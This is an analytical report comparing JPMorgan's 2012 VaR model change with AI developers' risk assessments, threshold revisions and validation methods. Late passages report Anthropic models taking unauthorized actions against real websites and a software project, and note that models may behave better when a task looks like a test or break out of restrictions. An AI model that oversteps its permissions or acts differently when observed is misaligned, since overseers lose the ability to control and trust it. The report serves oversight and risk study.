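The office's own risk managers were also in a weak position. Until January 2012 the most senior of them reported mainly to Drew and only secondarily to the bank's chief risk officer. According to *CFO* magazine, the bank's task force on the loss said that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. Goldman, the office's new chief risk officer, was still "learning the role" while the traders built up the positions. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) says that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio's growing complexity.

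In its *Form 8-K* (2013), JPMorgan Chase promised its board more systematic reports on model approvals and on breaches of important limits. A board committee would also have to agree before the bank hired or fired its chief risk officer. Reporting approvals and breaches together would have helped in January 2012, because a director who saw a breach listed beside a pending model change that would end it would almost certainly have noticed the connection.

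JPMorgan introduced a third version of the model in September 2012, which lowered the office's VaR by about 20%. By April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. This latest change reportedly made little difference to the average VaR. Some of the changes may have improved the model, but outsiders could not tell from the published figures.

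Forensic Legibility argues that the validators considered whether the new method was defensible, but paid too little attention to the fact that it would make the unit proposing it look less risky. This diagnosis is useful because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A unit that is over its limit should face a stricter review when it proposes a new model, even if its staff are honest and the model looks better.

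### A procedure for changes near a limit

JPMorgan's mistakes suggest five rules for any change that would lower a risk estimate when it is near or above a limit.

1. **Separate the proposal from the decision.** Anyone may report a fault in the model, including the people whose risk it measures. Someone who gains nothing from a lower estimate decides whether to change it and who does the work.
2. **Keep the old model and the old limit in force during the review.** A unit that is over the limit reduces its risk or asks for a temporary exception. Whoever grants the exception should assume that the new model will be rejected.
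3. **Run both models on the same positions and the same days.** The comparison should include a past period of stress, when models are most likely to disagree.
4. **Explain the difference.** The builders show how much each change contributes, and the validators recalculate the largest contributions themselves. Nobody may rely on a reduction that remains unexplained.
5. **Reset the limit when the new model takes over.** If the new model gives half the VaR for the same portfolio, a limit of $95 million becomes $47.5 million, unless the person responsible for the limit decides openly to allow more risk.

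Running the models side by side can reveal a large error fairly quickly. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a 95% VaR that is half the correct value will produce about 12 exceptions in 60 days, compared with 3 for a correct VaR. But the portfolio's reported losses in early 2012 were mostly below $10 million a day, so counting exceptions might not have revealed the error until it was too late. Requiring an explanation of why VaR had halved would have been more likely to expose the spreadsheet error in January.

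The last rule prevents a new model from loosening a limit by accident. JPMorgan's managers may have been willing to let the portfolio double, but they allowed it without having to make that decision, because they kept the $95 million limit when the new model halved the VaR.

This procedure is slow, and if the old model does overstate the risk, a bank may needlessly sell good assets at a loss while it waits. A temporary exception is the better solution, because a named manager accepts the extra risk for a fixed time and the old estimate stays visible.

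The rules are also deliberately one-sided, since a change that raises the risk estimate should take effect at once. This could make estimates too high over many revisions. Validators can correct that by reviewing the whole model on a fixed schedule, when no approval depends on the result.

### The three edits to the ransomware estimate

In the ransomware example, the estimate fell from $125 million to just under the $100 million limit when the assessors changed the number of attempts, the average damage and the last step. Under the procedure, $125 million remains the official estimate until someone outside the release team has reviewed all three changes.

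| Edits the reviewer accepts | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| None | $125 million |
| Attempts and damage | $101 million |
| Attempts and last step | $104 million |
| Damage and last step | $104 million |
| All three | $94 million |

Every pair of edits leaves the estimate above the limit, so the release depends on all three.

Suppose the cut in attempts comes from new incident reports that show only 900 a year. The reviewer should ask how many successful attacks the same reports show. If there were still 20, the success rate without AI was 20 / 900, or 2.2%, not 2%. The AI model multiplies that rate by 2.25, as before, so successful attacks still rise from 20 to 45, and the added harm is still $125 million. The edit lowered the estimate only because the assessors updated the number of attempts but not the success rate.

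To lower the damage figure, the assessors took $3 million off the highest plausible cost of an attack. They need a reason, such as better records of what past attacks cost. They should also look for costs the old range left out, since a rare $5 billion attack would matter far more than the $3 million they removed.

The change to the last step, from 0.25 to 0.24, is too small to test in practice. The developer would need about 7,500 independent trials to measure a 25% chance of success to within one percentage point. The figure should stay at 0.25 unless the experts who gave it have changed their minds and said why.

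The reviewer might accept the damage edit and reject the other two, which would leave the estimate at $112.5 million. The developer could then reduce the actual risk, as JPMorgan could have done in January 2012. If offering the model only to vetted customers keeps out a quarter of the attackers, the original estimate falls from $125 million to $94 million. The three edits produced the same figure, but with vetting, fewer criminals would have the model. The developer would still need evidence that the vetting works, and the reviewer should examine that evidence as carefully as the edits.

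## Checking an AI developer's assessment for approval pressure

In the ransomware example, a reviewer can trace the three edits because each one changes a number. Most assessments that AI developers publish end in a word or a level instead, so a reader checking for approval pressure has to look at how the developer chose its evidence, worded its thresholds and changed its rules.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

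| Developer | Who makes the decision | Form of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A phrase such as "very low" for each kind of threat |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A capability level, High or Critical |
| Google DeepMind | A governance body inside the company | Whether the model has reached a "Critical Capability Level" |
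| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Low, medium, high or critical |

All four companies have their own staff write the assessment. Each can also change the rules that bind it, and METR found update provisions in all twelve policies it compared.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the most explicit about who may change its thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, though they are also the two people who would find a threshold inconvenient. The board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The officer also approves releases, decides what unclear passages mean and receives reports of violations. Staff can report to another executive instead, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

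None of the four conclusions is a numerical risk estimate. Google DeepMind comes closest, because one of its thresholds for weapons refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. That is the quantity calculated in the ransomware example, but the threshold doesn't include a figure. xAI uses numbers, but they are mainly benchmark scores, not estimates of harm.

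Rating risk in words can obscure large changes in it. At least five times, Anthropic has rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions.

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Very low |
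| August 2026 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) first rated the risk "very low". In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but kept the same rating. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that gave the rating as "low" when the body of the document had "very low". If "very low" means anything under 1% a year, the risk could rise ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, without a change in the rating.

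### From a staff survey to "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI automates research and speeds up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to let AI systems with dangerous goals cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

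METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the steps behind that rating, partly with unpublished evidence, which makes them unusually visible. At least seven of the steps depended on a judgment that no measurement could settle.

| Judgment | What Anthropic chose | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Which fields to examine | AI research, as an early sign for the others | Separate evidence for each field |
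| What counts as dangerous | Full automation of the work | Also a large speed-up with people still in charge |
| What to use when tests stop being informative | Mainly a survey of 16 employees | A larger survey, plus measures of research progress |
| The lowest answer on offer | "<50% chance" | "<1% chance", or any percentage |
| Which answers to check | The five that implied higher risk | All 16, or none |
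| How to express the result | "Very low" | A probability |
| Whether the benefits justify the risk | They do | A risk limit set in advance |

Anthropic used the survey because most of its tests of independent work had become too easy for its models. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have had to choose the lowest answer.

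This is less damaging than it sounds, because replacing an entry-level researcher takes much less capability than automating a whole field. But METR pointed out that progress might still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out such a speedup.

Five of the 16 employees did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

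Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, in the opposite direction. Checking only the answers that implied high risk could only lower the result. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, because the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

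Sixteen people is also a small sample. If 17% of staff believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. It thought Anthropic's published evidence was inadequate to establish that conclusion. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the process behind it works. The months of use also came after the release, so they could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

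The last judgment relies least on measurement. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Anthropic may be right about its own value to the world, but a company is probably more likely to overestimate this benefit than almost any other.

### Thresholds and promises that changed

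Several of Anthropic's rule changes came close to a decision that they could affect.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | What happened nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Its security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main danger is users who get around safeguards, not theft of the model | It released the first models under that standard the same month |
| February 24, 2026 | It dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace | Two weeks earlier it had found it increasingly difficult to rule out a threshold for AI research |
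| May 26, 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons moved from AI that can "significantly help" to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The new wording better matches the threat | Its next Risk Report covered the period to July 15 |
| July 8, 2026 | The AI research threshold does not apply if AI only offsets a slowdown | The threshold should capture accelerating self-improvement | The period covered by the next Risk Report ended a week later |

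The February change was the largest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, it would lose the ability to do safety research and the world could end up less safe. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", and says it would still strongly consider pausing in some cases where the policy doesn't require it.

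Critics objected that people had relied on the old promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and asked to be held accountable for it. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but the company could just as well have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. Withdrawing the promise openly at least means that nobody will now rely on a pause that might not have happened.

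The weapons threshold is the clearest case where new wording may have affected a result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that replacing scarce experts is the main scenario but worries about considering only that route.

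The July change is easier to defend. The policy gives an example in which better methods and more computing power produce a ninefold gain in a normal year. At twice that pace, a year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain. Suppose the gain would have fallen to threefold without AI tools, but they keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, so the threshold should not apply. The change may not have mattered in August, since Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast.

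Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He would prefer them to honor it even then, despite some real drawbacks, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why a crossing should not count. But he also thinks a rule that developers could never relax would have to be weak from the start, and he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent release decisions were good.

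The timing of these changes is weaker evidence of approval pressure than it looks. Developers often discover that a threshold is badly worded only when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections would also cluster around releases. Some changes also added constraints. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of its Risk Reports. Readers need the developer to apply the old and new thresholds to the same AI model and publish both results, a procedure JPMorgan lacked for its VaR models.

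### Clauses that depend on rivals

In its policy, Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and one of those competitors cannot make a strong safety case. Anthropic decides which situation it is in and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

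OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a reader needs to know whether a rival's model would count as an alternative.

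The ransomware example shows the problem with these comparisons. Two developers have equally capable models, and either model alone would add $125 million of harm a year. If the first developer assumes that criminals can use the second one's model anyway, its release adds nothing. The second developer can make the same argument about the first. Both calculations are correct, but if both developers release their models, annual harm is $125 million higher than if neither did. Harm can also build up gradually. If five successive releases each add $25 million of annual harm beyond what available models already allow, each would pass a $100 million limit, although together they add $125 million.

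A baseline with a fixed date prevents this. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the AI models of 2023. A developer can still take its rivals into account later, when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy at least requires the company to publish the absolute risk as well. GovAI describes this as a way for Anthropic to signal that risk across the industry is too high, even if it decides to proceed.

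### Ratings that went up

In August 2026 Anthropic raised several of its risk ratings, whereas approval pressure should push ratings down. It moved misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to Webull, it also rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

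These decisions count against the idea that developers always find a way to approve. They are weaker evidence that pressure has no effect on ratings, because none of the higher ratings forced Anthropic to withdraw a product. The Next Web reports that the decision to raise the misalignment rating was also "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

Anthropic also corrected an earlier rating. In February it had called the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons very low but not negligible. It later discovered that for eleven months its filters against such weapons had not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors rated and tested its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. A search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic has raised its rating of the February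 risk to low. The February assessors had not considered these platforms, much as UBS left its super-senior tranches out of its risk reports. An honest assessor could easily make this mistake, and a developer that wants to approve a model has less reason to look for it.

Lack of time can have the same effect. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which can make it look less capable than it is. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed testing was worse. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include a plan to draw out a model's full capabilities.

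In August Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section. The 24-minute review called one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and said that two deserved more work than it had time for, but it published the report on schedule.

### Do developers' thresholds weaken older standards?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to developers setting these thresholds at all. A risk threshold expresses how much danger a society will accept. The first risk analyses of nuclear systems established such thresholds during the Cold War, and engineers still judge defense and other safety-critical systems against them. Nobody has agreed on equivalents for AI, and Khlaaf and West think the industry has substituted weaker standards of its own. They think acceptable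 levels of harm to human life should be decided through democratic deliberation.

Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned about military use of AI. The AI Now Institute, which published the paper, summarizes it as arguing that talk of an arms race and speculation about human extinction serve to justify deploying military AI quickly, even when it fails the reliability standards that apply to other dangerous technology. Khlaaf and West expect a race to the bottom that would harm US national security. They want military AI to meet the same established thresholds as any other safety-critical system.

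A model could meet one kind of standard and fail the other. A model that is useless for making weapons but misidentifies one target in a hundred could pass every threshold in a developer's safety framework, but it would still be unfit to select targets.

One reply is that the frameworks were never meant to replace other standards, and a military buyer can still demand proof of reliability. Anthropic describes its policy as covering only catastrophic risks and says it handles stricter legal requirements separately. It also thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety case is adequate, which is close to what Khlaaf and West want.

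Another reply is that the older standards do not fit frontier AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most existing standards for managing AI risk assume systems built for a narrow purpose, and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus on the newer ones. But Ziosi and colleagues also find that AI developers' emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it.

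Khlaaf and West's argument is strongest where AI takes over a job that already has a safety standard, such as controlling a weapon or a power plant. A developer's own threshold doesn't justify a lower standard for those jobs. New dangers such as automated AI research have no older standard to weaken, and removing the developers' thresholds would leave no limit in place. Khlaaf and West's point about who should choose the threshold applies in both cases.

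### The data a proper study would need

All of this evidence consists of individual cases and known incentives. No study has tested AI developers' assessments for bias the way economists have tested banks. The cases come mostly from Anthropic, partly because it publishes more about its reasoning and mistakes than its rivals do, and a developer that published nothing would appear to have fewer problems.

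Such a study would need four kinds of data:

- **Dated numerical estimates**, including drafts and assessments of models that the developer did not release.
- **A second estimate of the same model** from people with the same access who gain nothing from its release.
- **Differences in the value of approval** that have nothing to do with how dangerous the model is, such as a rival's launch date or a funding round.
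- **Outcomes**, or at least later measurements of what the model could do.

The third is the hardest to get. German banks provided it by accident during their gradual switch to Basel II. An AI developer could create something similar by having its staff assess a rival's model and its own without telling them which was which.

The study would also need about 130 pairs of estimates to detect a 25% bias, given the error sizes assumed earlier. A developer that rates four threats two to four times a year produces 8 to 16 ratings, so one company would need roughly 8 to 16 years. Twelve companies could provide enough pairs in about a year if they all published numbers, though successive ratings of similar models would be less informative than independent ones.

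### Questions to put to a published assessment

Until such data exist, a reader can still ask questions that an honest developer should be able to answer.

1. **Which result would have stopped the release, and when did the developer decide that?** If no survey answer or test score could have done so, the evidence did not affect the decision.
2. **How large could the risk be before the verdict changed?** Ask for a range of probabilities behind "low" or "very low", and for the harm they refer to.
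3. **Which tests could still have gone badly?** A test that every recent model passes can't show that the newest one is safe.
4. **Did the assessors check reassuring results as hard as alarming ones?** Ask for the answers people gave before anyone contacted them.
5. **Which users, platforms and versions of the model does the assessment leave out?** Contractors and the developer's own staff may have access without the usual safeguards.
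6. **Has the threshold changed since the last assessment?** If so, ask how this model would have fared under the old one.
7. **What is the risk compared with?** A baseline that includes rivals' latest models can make each release look harmless.
8. **How much of the evidence existed before the decision?** Months of safe use can support a verdict afterward, but they did not justify the release.
9. **Who approved the assessment, and could the same people change the rules?** Ask whether anyone who gains nothing from the release could have stopped it.
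10. **What happened to the developer's earlier ratings?** Corrections in both directions are a better sign than a perfect record.

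## Testing an estimate when the harm is rare

The most direct way to check a risk estimate is to compare it with what happened afterward. A bank can do this every trading day, because it has a new VaR and a new profit or loss each day. An AI developer that has estimated the risk of a disaster may have nothing to compare the estimate with for decades. It can test parts of the estimate, or the people who made it, but neither test fully replaces a record of outcomes.

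### The traffic-light rule

Bank supervisors count exceptions under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). A correct 99% VaR should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 trading days. A bank with up to four is in the green zone, and its capital multiplier stays at 3. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, and the multiplier normally rises to between 3.4 and 3.85 unless the bank can show that its model is sound. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the multiplier rises to 4.

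The yellow zone exists because such small counts can't reliably distinguish good models from bad ones. The table gives the chance of each result, assuming that days are independent. The second column also assumes that daily results are normally distributed.

| True exception rate | VaR too low by | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 0 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 12% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
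| 3% | 19% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

A model with twice the proper exception rate stays green about 44% of the time. Starting the yellow zone at four exceptions would cut that to 26%, but 24% of correct models would then land in yellow. More data helps slowly. After 1,000 days, when the bank has probably changed its model, a test that wrongly rejects 5% of correct models still passes about 15% of models with twice the proper rate.

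The Basel Committee sized the penalties to correct the error. If results are normally distributed, a VaR with twice the proper exception rate has to rise by a factor of about 1.14, which is equivalent to raising the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4. But the multiplier rises only when the test detects the error. On average it would be about 3.32 for this bank, compared with 3.05 for a bank with a correct model. The bank with the $100 million portfolio would therefore hold an average of about $21.3 million of capital with the low VaR and $22.2 million with the correct one, so the error would still reduce its capital requirement.

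In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2021) reached a similar conclusion from a theoretical model and data on 19 banks. She found that the penalties do little to make banks improve their models and can even encourage them to underreport risk. She also objects that newer Basel rules halve the penalties. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* cuts the largest penalty from 1 to 0.5, but it also cuts the basic multiplier from 3 to 1.5, so a red-zone result still raises the multiplier by a third.

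The newer rules also test each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year is no longer allowed to use its own model. This limit is lenient, since a desk with three times the proper exception rate would pass about 96% of the time.

It would also be worth copying for AI the rule that a day counts as an exception if a bank can't calculate its VaR or its profit for that day. When Anthropic's filters and logs were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, nobody recorded a problem there. Under a similar rule, those months would have counted as failures.

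### Three hundred quiet years

Suppose a developer claims that the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is below 1% a year. If the true chance is exactly 1% and years are independent, the chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% after about 300 years, so the developer would need about that many years without a catastrophe to support its claim with 95% confidence.

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on an event's probability is roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. This approximation is too high for small *n*, but the exact limit is still high. Ten years without an event rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26%.

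Combining the records of several companies helps only to a limited extent. Twelve developers would collect 300 company-years of records in 25 years, but they use similar methods and face the same attackers, so a year without an incident at any of them does not count as twelve independent observations.

The rule is more useful for events that a developer can easily test many times. If a model completes 3,000 test runs without breaking out of its restrictions, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% per run, provided the runs resemble real use. That may still be too high, since a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 breakouts a day if customers gave the model a million tasks a day. A model may also behave better when a task looks like a test than it would in ordinary use, which weakens the evidence from clean runs.

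### What ransomware counts could settle

Ransomware attacks are common enough to count. In the running example, the original estimate implies 45 successful attacks a year with the model, and the estimate with the three favorable edits implies 39 (900 attempts, each with a 4.3% chance of success).

If attacks are independent, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root. After four years the two estimates predict about 180 and 156 attacks, with standard deviations of about 13. The gap is still slightly less than two standard deviations, so telling the estimates apart takes more than four years of complete counts. The developer wants to release the model now and will probably have replaced it several times by the time those counts exist.

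Real counts are rarely complete, because some victims pay without reporting the attack. If 14% of successful attacks go unreported, only about 39 of every 45 will be counted, and collecting data for longer won't correct the undercount. Counting attacks also can't test the third edit, which lowered the average damage.

The same data can test a larger claim quickly. The example has 20 successful attacks a year without AI, and the difference between 20 and 45 would exceed two standard deviations within about four months. The counts would then be evidence against a forecast of no increase, but they could not show on their own that this particular model caused the rise.

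Outcomes can therefore expose an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two much sooner than one that someone has lowered by a quarter to get under a limit. Estimates of rare disasters are even harder to test. If one successful attack in a thousand causes $5 billion of damage, the model would lead to such an attack about once every 22 years. The developer would need about 67 years without such an attack to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

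### Trials that test one number

Partial validation means testing one component of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. For example, under newer rules, banks compare the daily profit or loss calculated by a trading desk's risk model with the result of fully revaluing the same positions. This test uses all 250 trading days instead of only the few worst, so it can reveal a risk missing from the model before that risk causes a large loss.

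The comparison first checks whether the two series rank the days in a similar order, and then whether gains and losses of each size are about equally common in both. A model that halved every gain and loss would pass the first check perfectly but fail the second, because for normally distributed results the gap between the two distributions would be about 0.16, above the limit of 0.12.

For AI misuse, the closest equivalent is a randomized uplift study, which compares people given an AI model with people who don't have it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the study's result with the risk model's estimate before using the result as an input to the risk model. Once the result is an input, it can no longer serve as an independent check on the estimate.

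Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory study of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks representing the main stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

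Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The interval also includes the factor of 2.25 from the ransomware example.

A standard two-sided test would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Partial progress was more informative. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The interval around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, also includes no effect.

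AI helped novices much more in tests on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The computer and laboratory results can both be right, because answering a question about an experiment is a different skill from carrying it out. A risk model that applied the fourfold figure to laboratory work would have overstated how much the 2025 models helped novices.

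A trial's result also applies only to the AI models it used. *RAND's Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Any benefit from AI was too small to be statistically significant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, with or without it. By June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that the AI agents available in April put offensive cyber abilities within reach of far more people, including those without special expertise. The second study compared AI agents with humans and did not repeat the trial, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer that relied on the trial's result that spring would have been seriously misled.

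GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that long, rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It proposes a separate series of trials, ideally every six months, to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. They may understate it because a hired novice may give up sooner than a determined attacker, or overstate it because an attacker may not have a fully equipped laboratory.

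### Which errors would change the decision

Assessors use sensitivity analysis to find which numbers are worth testing, varying each input to see how much the result changes. In the ransomware example, the estimate would fall to the limit if either the number of attempts or the average damage were 20% lower, or if any one of the four probabilities with the AI model were only 11% lower.

The four probabilities with the AI model matter most because the estimate counts only added harm. The assessors subtract the 20 attacks that would have happened anyway from the 45 successful attacks, so a small change in the 45 becomes a larger relative change in the remaining 25. An uplift study should therefore start with those four probabilities, but detecting the rise in the first step from 0.5 to 0.6 would take nearly 400 people in each group.

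Jackson and colleagues also recommend checking whether the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking suggests the risk model is coherent, though not that it is right. If the model leaves out a route of attack, varying its existing inputs will not reveal the omission.

Sensitivity analysis can also help someone who wants a lower estimate, because it identifies the input where a small change would lower the estimate most. The assessors should therefore record their evidence for each input before they run the analysis.

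### Scoring forecasts of smaller events

A developer can also test how well its experts forecast. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were reported (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). A developer can check forecasts like these within months, then ask the same people to estimate risks whose outcomes may not be known for decades.

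A common way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If such events happen 20% of the time, always forecasting 10% will average 0.17, and always forecasting 20% will average 0.16.

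The gap is so small that it exceeds twice its standard error only after about 250 independent questions. Someone who always says 1% does worse, and about 70 questions are enough to show it. A developer that asks its experts ten questions a year can detect only gross overconfidence. It can do better by pooling its records with other developers and asking about events that happen often, such as a new model passing a certain test or investigators finding AI-written code in a given month's attacks.

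Forecasts of AI capability can be checked especially soon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The first rate implies growth of about 2.8 times in a year and the second about 5.9 times. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends.

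An annual risk estimate based on the November trend would have been out of date within three months. The institute could correct its mistake quickly because it had published a number.

A good record on small events is only indirect evidence about large ones. An expert may predict test scores very well and still have no idea whether a successful attack would shut down a hospital or a country's power grid. Counts of VaR exceptions have the same weakness, because they show how often losses exceed VaR but not how large those losses are.

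### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

Some assumptions fail before any harm occurs. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held wanted developers to record each assumption with its evidence and their confidence in it, and then watch for news that undermines it. They thought such news should trigger a revision, because a fixed schedule alone can be too slow when AI changes quickly and wasteful when nothing has happened. The developer in the ransomware example could write a list like this:

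| Assumption | Evidence to watch | Trigger for a revision |
|---|---|---|
| The model brings successful attacks to 45 a year | Quarterly incident reports | 18 or more in a quarter |
| Attackers with the model avoid defenses half the time | Repeated tests against current security software | Success in more than 60% of tests |
| The model's abilities stay the same for a year | Scores with new tools and techniques | A score above any level the experts considered |
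| Vetting keeps out a quarter of attackers | Usage logs and banned accounts | A vetted account linked to a ransomware group |

The first trigger works like the traffic-light rule. If the estimate is correct, there should be about 11 successful attacks per quarter, and the chance of 18 or more, which would set off the trigger, is about 4%. If the true rate is twice as high, the trigger has an 86% chance of going off in the first quarter.

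The developer should also set a lower trigger at five attacks in a quarter. If the estimate is correct, five or fewer would be about as unlikely as 18 or more. Fixing both triggers in advance makes it harder for the assessors to reopen the estimate only when the news is good. Attackers or defenders could still set off either trigger by changing their behavior for reasons unrelated to the model, so a trigger should start a review and not determine the new figure.

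### The incidents of 2026

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic reported that Anthropic's models had taken unauthorized actions against real websites and a real software project during tests and internal use. The institute said the incident it reported had caused no harm, and Anthropic called the impact of the actions it reported minimal. These incidents are among the first outcomes that anyone can compare with a developer's published risk ratings. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low" in June and raised the rating to "low" in August.

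The June rating was about catastrophes, so the incidents do not refute it. But they count against assumptions such a rating might rest on, such as that a model will stop when it meets a restriction, or that staff will notice quickly if it doesn't. Some of the actions took place in July, so months without a reported incident are weaker evidence than they seemed at the time.

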